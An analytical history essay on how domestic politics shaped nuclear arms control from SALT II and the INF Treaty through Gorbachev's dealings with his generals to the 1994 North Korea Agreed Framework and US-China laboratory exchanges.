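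Equal numbers met the main demand of Jackson's amendment, but Jackson complained that the ceilings were too high. Like other critics, he also worried about throw-weight, the total load a missile can carry, because the Soviets' bigger missiles would eventually be able to carry more warheads.

By 13 November 1975, negotiators had drafted 20 articles and a protocol on checking which missiles carried MIRVs, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975). A week later, Reagan announced that he would challenge Ford for the Republican nomination.

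Two disputes remained. The first was over cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that fly low to avoid radar. The United States had a clear technical lead in them. The Soviets said the Vladivostok limits covered cruise missiles launched from bombers, while the Americans said the limits covered only ballistic missiles, which follow a high arc. The second dispute was over the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. The Soviets called it a medium-range aircraft that fell outside the talks, but the Pentagon argued that it could reach the United States if it refuelled in the air or didn't have to fly home.

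In January 1976 Kissinger, now secretary of state, went to Moscow and found the outline of a compromise. Bombers with long-range cruise missiles would count against the ceiling of 1,320, and the Soviet Union would give assurances restricting the Backfire. The Joint Chiefs and Donald Rumsfeld, the new defence secretary, objected. Ford then offered to postpone both questions and sign the rest, but Brezhnev refused.

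Meanwhile, Reagan was attacking Kissinger and détente. Ford narrowly won the first primary, in New Hampshire, in late February. On 1 March he told an interviewer that he no longer used the word "détente" and preferred "peace through strength". Reagan beat him in North Carolina three weeks later and then in several more states. Ford won the nomination in August by 1,187 delegates to 1,070, after accepting a party platform that criticised his own foreign policy. By then he had put SALT II on hold. He lost the general election to Carter by two percentage points.

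Only the election explains why Ford stopped using the word "détente." Its effect on the stalled SALT II treaty is harder to judge. The arguments over cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber began before Reagan entered the race, Pentagon officials had military reasons for their position, and Brezhnev rejected Ford's last offer. Carter, who faced no primary in his first two years, still took until 1979 to settle the same questions.

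But the 1979 settlement looked much like the compromise of January 1976, so a determined president could probably have closed the gap. Ford would have had to overrule the Joint Chiefs in the middle of the primaries and then defend the result against Reagan. According to Miller, he came to regret the delay. Signing might well have cost him the nomination, which he nearly lost anyway.

### Carter's fresh start

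Carter began by strengthening his reputation as a dove. In his inaugural address he called the elimination of all nuclear weapons the ultimate goal. He trimmed defence spending, and in June 1977 he cancelled the B-1 bomber. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, called that decision "politically costly", because critics took it as proof that Carter was disarming without getting anything in return. The B-1 was also part of what Nixon had promised the military in return for supporting SALT I, so Carter was breaking that bargain just before he needed to ask for similar support.

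Carter wanted to do more than finish Ford's treaty. According to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's papers on SALT II, he spoke of "wiping the slate clean" of Kissinger's proposals. In March 1977 he asked Moscow to accept a ceiling of between 1,800 and 2,000 launchers and bombers instead of 2,400, and to cut its largest missiles by about half. Jackson had pressed for such deep cuts. Brezhnev, who had used up political support at home to reach the Vladivostok terms, refused within days.

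This set the talks back for a time, and it gave opponents a standard that would make any later treaty look weak. The talks lost more time in the winter of 1978 to 1979, when Carter established full diplomatic relations with China. Time's *Carter's China deal may cause more trouble than he expected* reported that many State Department officials thought this had made Brezhnev hold back. Every delay moved the Senate's debate closer to the next presidential election.

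Carter and Brezhnev finally signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It set these limits until the end of 1985:

- 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers on each side, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981;
- within that total, 1,320 missiles with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles;
- within the 1,320, no more than 1,200 missiles with MIRVs, of which 820 could be on land;
- no more than ten warheads on any land-based missile, and only one new type of such missile for each side.

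SALT II would have required the Soviet Union to dismantle about 250 launchers or bombers. The United States would have had to give up about 30, and could have done so by scrapping bombers already in storage. Brezhnev promised separately not to build more than 30 Backfire bombers a year.

### The argument over SALT II

The critics worried most about the 308 very large missiles that the treaty let the Soviet Union keep. With ten warheads each, these could deliver 3,080. The United States had 1,054 missile silos, so the Soviets could in theory aim two warheads at every silo and still have almost a thousand left, plus the rest of their arsenal. Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator, and the Committee on the Present Danger, which he helped lead, argued that this might tempt Moscow to attack or, more plausibly, to use the threat of attack in a crisis.

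Critics also said the treaty should have counted the Backfire bomber. They doubted that Washington could detect cheating after the Iranian revolution closed American listening posts near Soviet test ranges. *SALT II*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, attacked the hope that arms agreements could build friendship, quoting Carter as an example. It argued that the two countries lacked the shared interests such a friendship would need.

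Defenders replied that the silos would be just as exposed without the treaty. The largest Soviet missile could have carried 20 warheads or more, so the limit of ten made the threat smaller and easier to plan for. About half of American warheads were in submarines, which Soviet missiles could not target, so an attack on the silos would still have brought devastating retaliation. The treaty also allowed every major weapon the United States planned to build, including Trident and long-range cruise missiles for bombers. The Joint Chiefs called the treaty a "modest but useful step".

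The treaty's defenders had the better case on the missiles themselves, since rejecting it would not have protected any silos. The critics had a stronger case for doubting Carter, because a treaty that allowed new American weapons would help only if the president built them, and he had already cancelled one. Voters were uneasy too. Miller cites a poll that the Committee on the Present Danger published in March 1979, in which 71 percent of those with an opinion opposed the treaty or wanted more protection for American interests, while 20 percent supported it. The group was campaigning against SALT II and had a motive to word the question in its own favour, so the gap may be exaggerated.

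### The search for an endorser

Two days after the congressional elections of November 1978, Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, wrote that the White House would have to win over 20 of 24 undecided senators and keep every vote it already had. The White House needed an endorser to do that. Carter later said that SALT II took as much negotiation inside the United States as with the Soviet Union.

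Carter turned first to the Joint Chiefs, who proved the easiest to win over. In early June 1979 he approved the MX, a new land-based missile with ten warheads, and the Chiefs backed the treaty by the time Senate hearings opened in July. Kreps and colleagues quote an unnamed Pentagon official who described a "silent bargaining process", in which the Chiefs used the treaty to strengthen American defences. Carter needed more than the military's support, though Nixon had needed little else in 1972.

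The White House had tried for years to win Jackson's support. It let General Edward Rowny, whom Jackson had championed, represent the Joint Chiefs on the negotiating team. Rowny resigned just before the Vienna summit, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, had helped Carter pass the Panama Canal treaties in 1978. He also wanted to be president. Carter's aides predicted in May 1979 that Baker might support SALT II if he could get "a huge and well-publicized price" from the administration. On 27 June, five days after Carter sent the treaty to the Senate, Baker came out against it.

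Carter's staff thought Sam Nunn of Georgia, a conservative Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, might be one of the few senators able to counter Jackson. Lawton Chiles of Florida told a reporter that on such a complicated subject "you look around for somebody you can trust".

Nunn had some doubts about verification, but his real concern was the defence budget. Carter had proposed raising it by 3 percent a year after inflation, and on 27 July he publicly resisted a bigger increase. On 2 August Nunn and two colleagues wrote to him asking for at least 4 to 5 percent.

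The difference compounds over time. If a defence budget starts at $100 billion, total spending over the next five years is about $547 billion with annual growth of 3 percent, about $563 billion with 4 percent, and about $580 billion with 5 percent. At the top of his range, Nunn was asking for about a third of a year's defence budget more than 3 percent growth would provide over five years.

Carter also had to consider the senators on his left. George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire had urged him in a March letter not to offset the treaty with weapons it didn't cover. Inflation was high, and his advisers feared he would appear to be buying votes. He moved slowly, offering part of the increase in October and about 4 percent on 12 December. Five days later Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to him about what they called an "ongoing slippage" in America's military position.

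This increase was only partly a concession to get SALT II approved. Soviet military spending and the seizure of American hostages in Iran that November also pushed Carter toward it. He later said he hadn't particularly minded Nunn's tactics, but he had resisted the figure for months, and he was making concessions before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Nixon had made no comparable concession to a senator.

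### Cuba, Iran and Afghanistan

The treaty lost momentum at the end of August 1979. News leaked that American intelligence had identified a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba, and Frank Church, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, announced it publicly. Church supported arms control, but he faced a hard re-election fight in Idaho, which Miller thinks explains his behaviour. The soldiers turned out to have been there since the missile crisis of 1962, but Carter had already called the situation unacceptable, and he had to back down when Moscow refused to move them. The affair delayed the hearings and made people doubt both American intelligence and Carter's competence.

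On 9 November, five days after the hostages were taken in Tehran, Church's committee sent the treaty to the full Senate by nine votes to six. That 60 percent majority was smaller than the two-thirds Carter needed in the Senate. In December the Armed Services Committee issued a hostile report that Jackson had written. Nunn voted against releasing it, and observers thought he was leaning towards the treaty.

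The Senate debate on the SALT treaty was also falling behind schedule. Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was dismayed that it would now run into the presidential primaries, according to a press report from late 1979, *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year*. He blamed a slow tax bill and the time the Armed Services Committee needed to study five-year projections of military spending. Bargaining over defence money could win votes for the treaty, but it also delayed a debate that Carter needed to hold soon.

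Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Byrd to delay the debate. Kreps and colleagues write that he withdrew the treaty, but Mohr (1980) reported in *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* that both men stressed it was still on the Senate's calendar. Democratic leaders had urged Carter to ask for the delay so that Republicans could not boast of forcing a withdrawal.

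### Would the Senate have approved it in August?

The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues quote, concluded that the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in the middle or at the end of August 1979. One conservative opponent told the *Washington Post*, "I smell ratification". The treaty's chances were probably best then because the Joint Chiefs had just testified for it, the news about Cuba had not yet broken, and Nunn had set a condition that Carter could meet.

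But Carter had not met that demand in August. He had just publicly resisted a larger increase, and he did not offer about 4 percent until December. Even then Nunn did not endorse the treaty. Jackson and Baker were already against it, so the administration would have gone into the vote without the support of any of the three senators it had courted. Mohr reported that even before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan, informal polls of undecided senators, one of them by the *New York Times*, had shown a serious possibility of defeat. The Senate was also in recess for most of August, and the Foreign Relations Committee had not finished its work.

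Caldwell's claim is therefore plausible only if we suppose that Carter had accepted Nunn's figure in July and that senators had moved unusually fast. The treaty probably had majority support that summer, but the two-thirds needed for ratification was never more than a possibility. It seems safer to say that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the treaty's chances in 1980 than that it defeated a treaty that was likely to pass.

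The contrast with Nixon is partly due to Soviet actions between 1972 and 1979. The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs and intervened in Angola and Ethiopia, which would have made it harder for any president to win support for a treaty. Carter's reputation added to the difficulty, because he had to spend more on defence to prove his commitment to it and Nixon didn't. Carter ended up with higher defence spending and no ratified treaty. In November 1980 he lost heavily to Reagan, who had called SALT II fatally flawed, though inflation and the hostages in Iran probably hurt Carter more than the treaty did.

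### Keeping to limits that nobody had ratified

Both governments kept to most of the SALT II limits anyway. They had done the same with the Interim Agreement when it expired in October 1977, each saying it would continue to observe the agreement while talks went on. In 1980 Carter announced that the United States would comply with SALT II as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar promise. Reagan, who had criticized the treaty, said in 1982 he would not undercut it if Moscow showed equal restraint.

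These promises had some effect. The Soviets retired older submarines and missiles as new ones entered service and stayed within the ceilings on MIRVs. In 1985 the United States took a missile submarine out of service to make room for a new Trident. But the Soviet Union never made the treaty's largest reduction, to 2,250 launchers and bombers. Reagan also accused Moscow of building a second new type of land-based missile and of encoding test data that Americans needed to check compliance. The Soviets denied breaking the limits and said the missile was an improved version of an old one.

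In May 1986 Reagan declared that the United States would no longer base its decisions on the SALT limits. That November the Air Force exceeded the ceiling of 1,320 by one when it put another bomber with cruise missiles into service. The treaty would have expired eleven months earlier even if the Senate had approved it.

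## 1981 to 1991: Reagan, Gorbachev and their critics at home

During Reagan's first term, the loudest critics of his Soviet policy wanted more arms control. He took office in January 1981 promising to rebuild American military strength, and NATO was preparing to put new American missiles in Western Europe. The nuclear freeze movement called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification on both sides. On 12 June 1982, between half a million and a million people rallied for a freeze in New York. That November, voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that put one on the ballot. The House of Representatives defeated a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed one in May 1983 by 278 to 149. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected it.

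### Whether a leader can pay for refusing to talk

None of these votes bound Reagan, but Congress controlled the money for his weapons. In 1983 moderate members of both parties made their support for the MX missile conditional on more flexible American proposals in the arms talks, and Reagan changed his position to keep their votes. This reversed the bargain Kennedy and Carter had made when they promised military spending to win support for treaties. Congress still cut the number of MX missiles he could deploy from 100 to 50.

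Reagan also changed his tone. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union "the focus of evil in the modern world". In January 1984, two months after Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe, he gave a conciliatory televised speech about the interests the two peoples shared. Walter Mondale, his Democratic opponent that year, supported the freeze and attacked him for never having met a Soviet leader. Reagan received the Soviet foreign minister at the White House in September, and in November he won 49 of the 50 states.

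Historians disagree about why Reagan changed. Granieri writes in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect* that the long-dominant account points to the coming election and to a NATO exercise in late 1983 that had frightened Soviet leaders. Granieri thinks this account underrates Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons. Reagan had written to Brezhnev proposing dialogue in the spring of 1981, while recovering from an assassination attempt. That November he offered the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrapped theirs. Both explanations can be true, since an election can affect when a president speaks without changing what he wants. But Reagan won so easily, in a growing economy, that there is little sign voters would have punished him for staying hostile. Not negotiating hurt him in Congress instead.

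George Bush, Reagan's vice president and successor, said in 1992 that "we didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd" and that strength had worked. Wittner disputes this in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, pointing out that Mikhail Gorbachev and two of his senior advisers denied that American military power had overawed them. They had an obvious interest in denying it, but the Soviet position barely moved during the first four years of Reagan's build-up and changed quickly once Gorbachev took power in March 1985.

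### What the INF Treaty removed

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev accepted most of the zero option, but only as part of a package that also restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile defence based partly in space. Reagan refused. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped this condition. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton trace his decision to a memorandum from Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's advisers. Yakovlev argued that, with the Republican right so strong and an election approaching, Gorbachev had to sign a separate agreement on these missiles soon if he hoped to conclude a larger one before Reagan left office. American domestic politics thus helped to produce a Soviet concession, much as Schelling's conjecture would predict.

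Reagan needed an agreement too. In November 1986 Americans learned that his officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. He noted in his diary that by early December 60 percent of the public did not think he was telling the truth.

The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including those in storage and those with conventional warheads. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. These had carried only about 4 percent of the two countries' nuclear warheads, and each side could remove the warheads before destroying the missiles. The treaty also left out missiles on ships and aircraft. The Americans were ahead in these, as *Five Years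 without the INF Treaty* (Chekov, 2024) points out.

Unlike the test ban and SALT, the treaty let inspectors into both countries. Each government declared where its missiles were, and the other sent inspectors to check the figures and watch the missiles being destroyed. In the first years each side could also make up to 20 short-notice visits a year to listed sites. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah. The complete ban made inspection easier, because a single missile would prove a violation. The hardest case was the Soviet SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that looked much like the banned SS-20 and came from the same factory. The Soviets agreed to open its shelters so that American satellites could photograph what was inside. In March 1987 they had even proposed inspections anywhere at any time,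 which was more than the Americans would accept on their own soil.

### The conservative attack on Reagan

In December 1987 the conservative organisers Howard Phillips and Richard Viguerie founded an "Anti-Appeasement Alliance" to fight the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Hit Reagan on Treaty* reported that Phillips called Reagan "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda". The following month an advertisement in the *Washington Times* compared Reagan to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938. Granieri attributes the comparison to the newspaper, but Unredacted's *The Conservative Caucus in 1988* (2010) reproduces it as an advertisement, so the comparison is weaker evidence of what conservative editors thought.

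More serious opposition came from Nixon and Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I. In May 1987 they published a joint essay in *National Review*, a conservative magazine that had long supported Reagan. The issue's cover read "Reagan's Suicide Pact". They argued that removing nuclear weapons without also reducing the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces might leave Western Europe exposed. The Heritage Foundation's *INF Arms Control* argued that Moscow was using such talks to separate Western Europe from the United States. NATO would still have nuclear bombs, artillery and submarine missiles, but the worry about conventional forces was reasonable at the time, since Gorbachev did not announce large troop cuts until December 1988.

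Some hawks also thought Reagan's negotiators were too trusting. In *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (Trachtenberg, 2026), Robert Joseph, an American official at the Washington summit, says the Soviets asked to shorten their SS-20 launchers and use them for farming. He says the chief American negotiator agreed at once, and the launchers later went to a nuclear-armed ally. Joseph was speaking almost 40 years afterwards and did not name the ally.

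Reagan responded harshly, saying that his critics "down in their deepest thoughts, have accepted that war is inevitable", according to Time's *An Offer They Can Refuse*. In the race to succeed him, Bush defended the treaty, while most of his Republican rivals opposed it or, like the Senate leader Bob Dole, at first withheld support. Bush won the nomination and then the presidency, so supporting the treaty evidently did not ruin a candidate with Republican voters.

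### The Senate's conditions and the vote

Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican from North Carolina, led the opposition in the Senate. He argued that Gorbachev had no authority to sign the treaty because he was a party official, not the head of government. He also proposed changes to the text, any of which would have forced the two governments to renegotiate. The Senate voted 89 to 9 against his amendment allowing withdrawal if either side had supplied false information, according to Voteview, a database of roll-call votes. Senator Steve Symms lost by 87 to 10 when he tried to delay the treaty until the president certified that the Soviets were obeying the 1963 test ban.

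The condition most damaging to Reagan came from Democrats. His administration had claimed that the 1972 ABM Treaty allowed tests of his planned missile defence, contrary to what senators believed they had approved. Robert Byrd, now majority leader, therefore attached a provision barring any president from changing the Senate's understanding of the INF Treaty without its consent. Twenty Republicans supported it. Reagan questioned whether it was constitutional, but he wanted the treaty approved before he met Gorbachev in Moscow at the end of May. The Los Angeles Times article *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* described the provision as the concession needed for a quick vote. Senators had also found flaws that the administration had missed, and Secretary of State George Shultz had to return to Geneva to settle them with the Soviets.

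Diplomats had feared that election-year politics would delay the vote until 1989, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2012), but the date of the summit forced a decision. On 27 May 1988 the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. Helms, Symms, two other Republicans and the Democrat Ernest Hollings voted against it.

Helms needed 34 votes to block the treaty, and the Los Angeles Times' *GOP* had counted only about a dozen hard-line senators after the Washington summit. Democrats controlled the Senate and mostly wanted arms control, whoever negotiated it. Republican critics had no rival leader to turn to. Reagan had filled that role himself in 1976, and he could not run again in 1988. The Joint Chiefs raised no serious opposition. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's hawkish defence secretary until November 1987, endorsed the treaty and pointed out that he had originally proposed it.

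The treaty's terms also helped it win approval. The Soviets accepted an American proposal, destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States and admitted inspectors, which answered the main complaints against SALT II. A Democratic president might well have won approval for the same treaty, but would probably have faced more Republican opposition and had to offer more defence spending. The case is therefore weak evidence for the hawk's advantage. Reagan left office in January 1989 with the highest final approval rating of any president since the Second World War.

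### Gorbachev and his generals

Gorbachev depended on senior party figures and military officers rather than on voters or a genuine legislature. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, the parliament's standing body, approved the INF Treaty unanimously. Gorbachev began with a concession that brought nothing in return. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but Reagan refused. Gorbachev extended the halt several times while American testing continued, then resumed testing in February 1987. For 18 months his critics could say that he was holding back Soviet weapons while the Americans improved theirs.

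Gorbachev was more careful with his next proposal. In January 1986 he called for the abolition of all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, using a plan that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had drafted with a few colleagues. Akhromeyev seems to have expected the Americans to refuse, but his authorship served, perhaps unintentionally, as an endorsement. Gorbachev's biographer Andrei Grachev, whom Savranskaya and Blanton cite, thought that Gorbachev trapped the military into supporting deep cuts by adopting the plan.

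That support weakened over the SS-23, a new missile that the Soviets called the Oka. They had tested it only to 400 kilometres, which put it below the treaty's lower limit of 500. In April 1987 Shultz warned that the United States would have to deploy similar missiles in Europe if the Soviets did not include it in the treaty. Gorbachev agreed. He and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, kept Akhromeyev out of the meeting until the talks had moved on to other weapons. Press reports the next day made it look as though Akhromeyev had been there throughout.

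The Soviet Union had to destroy 239 of these missiles. Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, called the concession a "state crime". Then, in late May, Mathias Rust, a young West German, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with Dmitry Yazov, whom he thought more loyal. Gorbachev did not announce the concession to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, until July, and officers who tried to reopen the question were threatened with party discipline.

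Papers for a meeting of senior officials that October complicated the officers' complaint. They gave a modified version of the missile a range of up to 600 kilometres and suggested not telling the Americans. Even so, Chekov writes that Russian officers and arms makers went on citing the SS-23 as proof that the treaty was unfair. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. By then China, which the treaty did not bind, had built much of its arsenal around missiles of the kind it banned.

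Gorbachev took a larger risk in December 1988, when he told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men without waiting for NATO. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, found that Akhromeyev and much of the Politburo opposed unilateral cuts. Gorbachev won their consent by describing his plan in general terms, without the numbers. He knew what had happened when Khrushchev cut the army in 1960.

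### The coup of August 1991

On 19 August 1991 a group of senior officials announced that they had taken power, while Gorbachev was under house arrest in Crimea. They included the head of the KGB, the prime minister, the vice president and Yazov. Akhromeyev returned from holiday to help them. The coup collapsed within three days, after troops failed to move against Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, and the crowds defending him. Akhromeyev killed himself soon afterwards.

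The timing of the August 1991 coup suggests that the plotters were acting against a new union treaty rather than START, the treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons that Gorbachev had signed less than three weeks earlier. The union treaty, which he was due to sign on 20 August, would have transferred much of Moscow's power to the republics. In their public appeal, the plotters focused on the country's break-up, economic ruin and crime, though they also complained that Soviet citizens had lost respect abroad. Arms agreements contributed to that last grievance, along with the loss of Eastern Europe and the reunification of Germany, and they had made officers he needed distrust him.

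They do not explain the end of the Soviet Union that December. Output was falling, shops were short of food, and the government was printing money to cover its deficit. Lithuania had declared independence in March 1990, and more than 90 percent of Ukraine's voters chose independence on 1 December 1991. The INF Treaty made little difference to the economy. One Soviet general expected it to save just over $80 million, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Pact to Free Troops, Save $80 Million, Soviet Military Says".

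### Goldfien's reading of the two leaders

Goldfien argues that Reagan needed a hawk's reputation to win Americans' support, while Gorbachev could act as a dove because Soviet voters could not remove him. Each also valued the other's stance. In July 1986 Nixon urged Gorbachev to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for a more dovish president, and Gorbachev later wrote that what mattered most about Reagan was how far Americans trusted him. Reagan saw Gorbachev as a new kind of Soviet leader, and Goldfien found no evidence that Reagan worried that Soviet public opinion would block an agreement. Gorbachev had replaced the veteran foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and promoted officials who shared his views, since he did not need hawks around him to reassure the public.

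This account overlooks that the threat to Gorbachev came from other Soviet officials, not voters. Party colleagues had removed Khrushchev, and Gorbachev's own ministers tried to remove him. He hid one major concession from his generals and kept the size of another vague, which he would not have needed to do if he had been free to act as he liked. Bowen writes that Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, thought hardliners could easily oust Gorbachev, and this was one reason they slowed relations down in 1989.

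Goldfien argues that Soviet marshals were too well informed for a hawk's reputation to sway them. That may be right about persuasion, but the generals' objections also concerned their weapons, budgets and role in decisions, and better information would not have removed those objections. Goldfien explains well why Gorbachev could offer so much, but says less about how doing so hurt him at home. A more hawkish Soviet leader might have kept the army's trust, though he would have been less likely to give up the missiles.

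## 1992 to 1999: North Korea, China's weapons laboratories and two treaties in the Senate

Bill Clinton became president in January 1993, and from January 1995 he faced a Congress that Republicans controlled. Congress never voted on his nuclear deal with North Korea, but the deal depended on money from Congress every year. Allegations of spying ended cooperation between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. Jesse Helms, who had fought the INF Treaty, now chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and held up a vote on a chemical weapons ban until Clinton made concessions. In 1999 Republicans instead used their control of the Senate's timetable to bring a nuclear test ban to a vote before its supporters were ready.

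### Oil and reactors for North Korea

In 1994 North Korea had one small working reactor at Yongbyon, which could make about 7 kilograms of plutonium a year. It was building two larger ones that could have made another 200 kilograms a year, enough for about 50 bombs. That spring it unloaded the small reactor's fuel, which held enough plutonium for five or six bombs. Clinton's officials prepared to seek United Nations sanctions and studied an attack on the site.

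The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze its reactors and the plant that separated plutonium from their used fuel, and eventually to dismantle them. International inspectors would monitor the freeze. In return, the United States would organise a group of countries to build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. Until the first one was running, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to supply the reactors and the oil.

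North Korea could put off fully accounting for its past plutonium production until much of the first reactor was built. It then had to satisfy the inspectors before KEDO delivered the reactor's nuclear parts, because American law barred exporting them to a country that was breaking its inspection agreement.

Critics asked why the Americans hadn't offered coal-fired power stations, which were cheaper and faster to build. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, said he had tried and the North Koreans had refused. In a 2020 study of the deal, Lawrence found little evidence that the Americans had tried seriously. He argues that both sides saw the reactors as a commitment, because they would tie North Korea to Western fuel and expertise for decades and the money spent on them would give other governments a reason to stay involved. But this reasoning was hard to explain to voters, and critics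 saw the reactors as a reward for blackmail.

Clinton did not ask Congress to approve the deal. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* calls it an executive agreement, which would make it binding. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, concluded that it was a non-binding political agreement, as did the State Department. Officials said they had not wanted to be legally bound to supply reactors and oil, so that they could respond freely to North Korea's behaviour. The auditors warned that such agreements can pressure Congress to pay for commitments it had little part in making.

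### Congress and the oil money

Republicans won both chambers of Congress 18 days after the signing, taking the House for the first time in 40 years. Many of them thought the deal was appeasement. They could affect it in two ways, by refusing the yearly money for oil or by blocking the nuclear cooperation agreement that the reactors would probably need, although Clinton could veto an attempt to block the agreement.

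The administration knew Congress would not pay for the reactors, so it persuaded South Korea and Japan to cover nearly all of the estimated $4.6 billion cost. The United States was mainly responsible for the oil. In 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress he expected the United States to contribute $20 million to $30 million a year, with other countries paying the rest. Few gave much, and Kuwait refused several times. KEDO started 1998 $47 million in debt. By that July, other governments had contributed a total of $52 million for oil and the United States about $120 million.

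Craig Thomas, the Republican chairman of a hearing that month, said that as far as he could learn, Congress had granted every request for oil money in full (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework*, 1998). He suspected that the administration had set its first estimate too low and then hesitated to ask a hostile Congress for more. A State Department official admitted that the estimate had been too optimistic. The administration was still asking for only $35 million for the following year, although a year's oil cost $55 million to $65 million. Congress seems to have held up the oil mostly by making officials reluctant to ask for enough money.

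Congress threatened to cut off the money that autumn, then approved the full $35 million with conditions attached. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Okays KEDO Funding; Japan Lifts LWR Funding Block* (1998) explains that the president could waive these conditions for national security reasons, so critics could show their displeasure without ending the deal. By the end of October, KEDO had delivered 315,000 of the 500,000 tons of oil due that year. Oil prices later rose, and the yearly bill passed $100 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

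The reactors were even further behind. North Korea caused some of the delay by resisting a South Korean design for months and by landing commandos in South Korea from a submarine in 1996. Japan suspended its part in the financing for several weeks in 1998 after a North Korean rocket flew over Japanese territory. KEDO's contractors did not pour concrete for the first reactor until August 2002.

### Who broke the deal

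In October 2002, the Bush administration announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which offers a second route to a bomb. KEDO stopped oil deliveries from December. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted its small reactor and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

President Bush said in March 2003 that the United States had honoured its side of the Agreed Framework and North Korea had not. His claim about North Korea was much stronger than his claim about the United States. The agreement committed North Korea to carrying out an earlier declaration with South Korea in which both had renounced uranium enrichment. But American oil had arrived late year after year, and the promised reactors were nowhere near completion.

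North Korea may have been insuring itself against an American failure to deliver if it began enrichment only after these delays, but if it began in 1994, it probably never meant to give up the bomb. In *North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Efforts Shrouded in Mystery*, Kerr compared the starting dates that American officials gave. Most fell between 1997 and 1999. Secretary of State Colin Powell said in December 2002 that the programme was four or five years old, then told Congress three months later that it had begun "before the ink was dry" on the 1994 agreement. The CIA's report of November 2002 put the start of the centrifuge effort only about two years earlier. Kerr noticed that more recent estimates tended to give earlier dates. New intelligence could explain that, but by 2003 the administration also had a political reason to prefer an early date.

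Lawrence believes that North Korea adjusted its nuclear work to KEDO's progress and hedged more with each delay. Susan Koch, a former arms control official whose remarks appear in Trachtenberg's collection, thinks American military threats made North Korea sign the deal, "although not to honor it". The physicist Siegfried Hecker visited North Korea seven times between 2004 and 2010. *Hinge Points*, which he wrote with Serbin, argues that the country's leaders pursued diplomacy and weapons together and never fully abandoned either. If so, delay may have encouraged enrichment, but faster deliveries might not have prevented it.

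Whatever North Korea's motives were, there was a case against ending the deal in 2002, because the country's plutonium programme was still frozen and its two larger reactors had decayed beyond repair. The Berggruen Institute's *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point* describes the enrichment programme as barely under way at that time. American officials were more alarmed, and one testified in March 2003 that the programme was probably months from producing bomb material. *North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2021) estimates that North Korea had no nuclear weapons in 2000, but had enough material for four to six in 2008 and about 45 in 2020, though all these figures are very uncertain.

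Domestic politics also made the deal easy to abandon. By Lawrence's figures, American allies had put nearly $2 billion into the reactors, but Clinton had kept the American share small to avoid a fight in Congress and had made no legal commitment. Bush therefore gave up little by leaving, and the Republicans in Congress had long wanted him to change the terms.

### American scientists in China's weapons laboratories

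In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Energy Department to start scientific exchanges with China's nuclear laboratories, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998). Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, led the effort. China kept track of its plutonium and enriched uranium with a system modelled on the Soviet one, which relied heavily on guards and trusted staff. The Soviet system had failed in Russia after 1991, when thieves stole nuclear material from poorly guarded sites.

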